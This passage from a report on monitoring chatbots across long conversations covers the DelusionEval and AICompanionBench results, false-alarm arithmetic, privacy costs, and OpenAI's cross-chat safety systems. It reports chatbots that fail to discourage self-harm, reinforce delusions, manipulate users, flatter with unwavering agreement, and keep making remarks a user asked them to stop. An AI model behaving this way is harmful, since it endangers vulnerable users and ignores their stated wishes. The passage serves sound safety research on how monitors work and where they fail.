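*DelusionEval* uses conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, mostly the general-purpose model GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues gave newer models 589 excerpts from these conversations, had each model write the next reply at every point, and scored the replies for 16 behaviours linked to delusions. The excerpts ran to about 20 messages at most, but in separate tests the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation.

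Longer message histories often led to worse replies. In one comparison, 30.0% of replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm, and adding 350 earlier messages raised that share to 41.1%. Every extra 100 messages raised romantic and similar behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, but had no clear effect on flattery.

A monitor's designers can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured in short chats will hold in long ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for triggering an alarm and found that a single, carefully chosen threshold worked well. It also warns that such a threshold doesn't account for how scores may change as a conversation goes on. If ordinary conversations also tend to score higher after several hundred messages, the threshold will produce more false alarms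 for the people who talk to a chatbot most.

### Companion chats and role-play

Companion chatbots are harder to monitor because so much of what they write is fiction. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 2,123 excerpts of Replika conversations from Reddit and labelled each one as harmless or as one of eight kinds of harm. They then had 20 language models label the same excerpts. The best model, GPT-4o, chose the right category about 86% of the time, while the worst did so 26% of the time.

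The models varied even more in how often they wrongly flagged the 465 harmless excerpts. Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90% of them, GPT-4o 25%, and Qwen3-4B only 3%, though Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy was just 53%. In one harmless excerpt, the user and Replika were acting out an escape from kidnappers, and some models labelled it physical aggression.

These rates would be disastrous for a monitor, but they probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers had used six smaller models to search a much larger collection and kept only excerpts that at least four called unsafe, so the harmless excerpts were ones that models tend to get wrong. The accuracy figures, however, may be too high, because the human annotator looked at the models' answers before settling the final labels.

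Role-play also caused trouble when Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on the same excerpts. The language model alone flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming to have a body. About 77% of those replies contained an action between asterisks, the usual way to write a stage direction, compared with 25% of the others. The researchers had left role-play out of their training data and weren't sure whether the model was wrong to flag these replies.

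A monitor could record when a role-play scene starts and ends. It should still check the messages in between, because the word "stop" may be part of the story or a real refusal. If a user types it outside the character's voice, or repeats it, the monitor should treat it as a real refusal.

The labels in *AICompanionBench* also don't separate welcome sexual messages from unwelcome ones. Its category for sexual behaviour includes both advances that the user refused or asked the chatbot to stop and sexual conversations that the user enjoyed. A classifier that learned the category perfectly would flag Ruth's conversations in the same way as those of someone who had paid for a romantic chatbot. The average excerpt has only seven messages, so the collection can't be used to test whether a model would recognise a pattern of thirty unwelcome compliments.

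All 20 models had trouble identifying manipulation. For each model, fewer than 80% of the excerpts it labelled as manipulation were in fact manipulation. Guilt and flattery are usually polite, so manipulation is the category closest to mild replies, and the result is discouraging for using these models without further training.

### Lessons from cyberbullying

Researchers who study bullying on social media ran into the same limitation years earlier, because many of their first detectors judged one post at a time. Later work looked at sessions, which consist of a post, the comments under it and details such as their timing. *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022), a survey of the field, recommends accounting for repetition and unequal power when collecting data and designing experiments. *SCCD* (2025), a collection of Chinese sessions, rates each bullying session as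 low, medium or high in severity. It also labels individual comments, so a moderator could see which ones led to a verdict.

Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020), in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, measured how poorly a detector performs when it uses only wording. They showed people tweets with the surrounding thread and asked about five features of bullying. One was repetition, which they defined as at least two aggressive messages to the same target, from either the tweet's author or someone else in the thread. They then trained classifiers to predict each answer.

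A classifier that used only the tweet's text recognised aggressive language well, with an F1 score of 83.5%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier would score 100%.) For repetition, a classifier that used only the tweet's words and short phrases scored 10.8%. Adding information about the thread and the relationship between the two people raised this to 28.7%, which is still far too low to use.

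The task was hard partly because repetition was present in only 6.6% of the tweets, and the people labelling them often disagreed about it. The methods are also much older than today's language models. But the main reason for the low score, that a tweet doesn't contain the tweets before it, would still apply to a better model.

A chatbot company has some advantages in detecting a pattern because it has the whole history, knows which account received each reply, and doesn't have to work out how two strangers are related. The social media research is less helpful for mild messages. Ziems and colleagues first used a classifier to select aggressive tweets, so their data would have excluded a long series of polite ones.

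### How many alarms would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector will flag many ordinary users if it checks enough replies. In a sample of 10,066 replies by general-purpose models from WildChat, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5%. Suppose that rate applies to every ordinary user and that each flag is independent of the others. A user who receives 200 replies can expect 3 flags, and the chance of getting at least one is:

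1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An alarm at the first flag would therefore include nearly everyone. If the company waits for ten flags, only about 0.098% of ordinary users will reach that number by chance. (The Poisson approximation, a common shortcut, gives 0.11%.)

Even with such a low false-alarm rate, many alarms could be wrong, because real cases may also be rare. If 1,000 users in a million are receiving persistent unwelcome replies and the monitor catches 80% of them, it raises 800 correct alarms and about 984 false ones. About 45% of its alarms are then correct, or 42% with the Poisson figure. With only 100 real cases, the share would fall to about 8%.

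Nobody has measured how many real cases there are. As a rough comparison, OpenAI has estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Those are different problems, but their estimated rates are close enough to 0.1% that it isn't an absurd guess.

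The assumption that flags are independent is much less safe, since flags clustered strongly in *DelusionEval*. Clustering leaves the average number of flags unchanged but gives more people very high totals, and the alarm depends on high totals. The table shows two ways this could happen. In both, ordinary users still average 3 flags each, and the monitor still catches 800 real cases.

| Assumption about ordinary users | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are right |
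|---|---|---|
| Flags are independent | 984 | 45% |
| After one flag, the next reply is five times as likely as usual to get one | About 2,150 | 27% |
| A tenth of users have a flag rate of 6%, and the rest 1% | About 76,500 | 1% |

The last row is the most worrying because it's quite realistic. People who enjoy romance or role-play with a chatbot could easily get six times as many flags as people who use it for spreadsheets. Most of the romance and role-play users would set off the alarm, and nearly all of those alarms would be false.

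Counting only flags that follow a stop request would make alarms much more accurate. If 2% of ordinary users had made a relevant request, and role-players were no more likely than others to have done so, the 76,500 false alarms would fall to about 1,530. If every user who was actually being harassed had also made one, about 34% of alarms would be correct. However, the monitor would miss anyone who had refused in a way it didn't detect, or who had given up objecting.

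The flag threshold should also rise with the number of replies in the window. At the same rate, a user with 1,000 replies can expect 15 flags and has about a 93% chance of reaching ten.

The 1.5% figure is doubtful because the language model alone flagged only 0.4% of replies in the same WildChat sample. The two-stage detector flags a reply only if the model also flags it, so its rate should be no higher than the model's. If the true rate is 0.4%, almost no one would reach ten flags by chance, although clustering could still produce false alarms. A company should measure the rate on its own product before choosing a threshold.

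### The privacy cost

A pattern monitor has to store information about people. Akpinar and colleagues try to limit how much by analyzing only the chatbot's replies. They also recommend that companies encrypt the results, restrict access to them, delete them when no longer needed and never use them to judge a particular user.

Reading only the chatbot's replies is a sensible privacy precaution when monitoring for the eight behaviours, but it wouldn't work for unwelcome behaviour, because the monitor would miss the user's request to stop. It also doesn't keep everything private, since thirty replies about someone's weight reveal a good deal about that person.

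A company could process a stop request when it arrives, then store only a short rule, such as "no remarks about weight, starting Tuesday", and a running total of replies that break it. This is much less than a transcript, but some rules would still be very sensitive. For example, "Don't mention the miscarriage" reveals what the user wanted to keep out of the conversation. Users should at least be able to read and delete these rules.

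Privacy also makes monitors harder to test. Moore and colleagues limited each conversation in their public release to about 20 messages, partly because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details from longer ones. Outside researchers will rarely have the real conversations they need to test whether a monitor works over three months.

Stored records can also end up with a company the user has never dealt with. Character Technologies is in bankruptcy, and a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the Character.AI app and its users' chat histories, according to a blog post by Brinsa, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. A list of the subjects that most upset each user would make such a package more valuable, which is a good reason to delete the list early.

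### What an alarm should trigger

Since most alarms may be false, the first response should do little harm when it is mistaken. The simplest option is for the application to remind the model of the stop request by adding it to the model's input before the next reply, and the user need not know. In the tests of instruction-following in long conversations, compliance recovered after a new instruction and then fell again, so one reminder probably won't be enough. The application could repeat the reminder before every reply and check each draft before the user sees it. In SIM-VAIL, replacing one bad reply with a calmer one made the next few less concerning, which is some reason to act early.

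The company could also turn off notifications about a subject the user has asked not to hear about, since she is unlikely to miss them. If it isn't clear whether her request still stands, for example after a role-play, the app could ask her. It should ask rarely, because a weekly question about whether she still wants to avoid the subject of her weight would be another unwelcome message.

Human review is better suited to cases where these steps have failed or the replies are dangerous. With independent flags, a service with 100 million users would get about 178,000 alarms for every 200 replies per user. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes to read each history, reading them all would take about 44,600 hours. With the uneven flag rates in the last row of the table, it would take nearly two million hours. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes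 a tiny team that already "cannot keep up" with disturbing content in ChatGPT.

A person who reviews a complaint may also misunderstand it. After Allan Brooks recovered from his delusions, he reported the harm to OpenAI's support staff and offered them his full transcripts. Adler found that they replied by explaining how to change what ChatGPT called him and which memories it stored. Reviewers need the authority to change how the chatbot treats a user, and a way to tell engineers when many users have the same complaint.

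An alarm also creates evidence. If a company logged a warning that its chatbot was ignoring requests to stop and then did nothing, it would find it harder to persuade an English court that it couldn't have known.

### What OpenAI tracks across conversations

OpenAI already looks beyond single messages for some kinds of danger. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The staff may ban the user, escalate the case or dismiss it. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

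OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system that carries information from one chat to another in safety summaries, which are short factual notes a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The tests used difficult conversations designed for testing, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

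A system that relies on accumulated history can miss a single serious message. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research group at Common Sense Media, tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that the alerts depend on account history rather than on how serious a message is, although it can't see how OpenAI's system works. A company should run a pattern monitor alongside a per-message filter, because each can catch what the other misses.

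These systems mostly look for signs that a user is in danger or may be dangerous. Tracking the chatbot's own conduct is a different task, and OpenAI has had some of the tools for it since at least 2025. Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to check ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The classifiers flagged more than 85% of the messages for unwavering agreement, Futurism reports. In an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler described that signal as "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

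OpenAI's descriptions of its systems don't mention counting how often ChatGPT repeats something a user has refused. OpenAI could adapt its safety summaries to carry a user's request to stop from one chat to the next, but it would have to keep the request until the user withdrew it.
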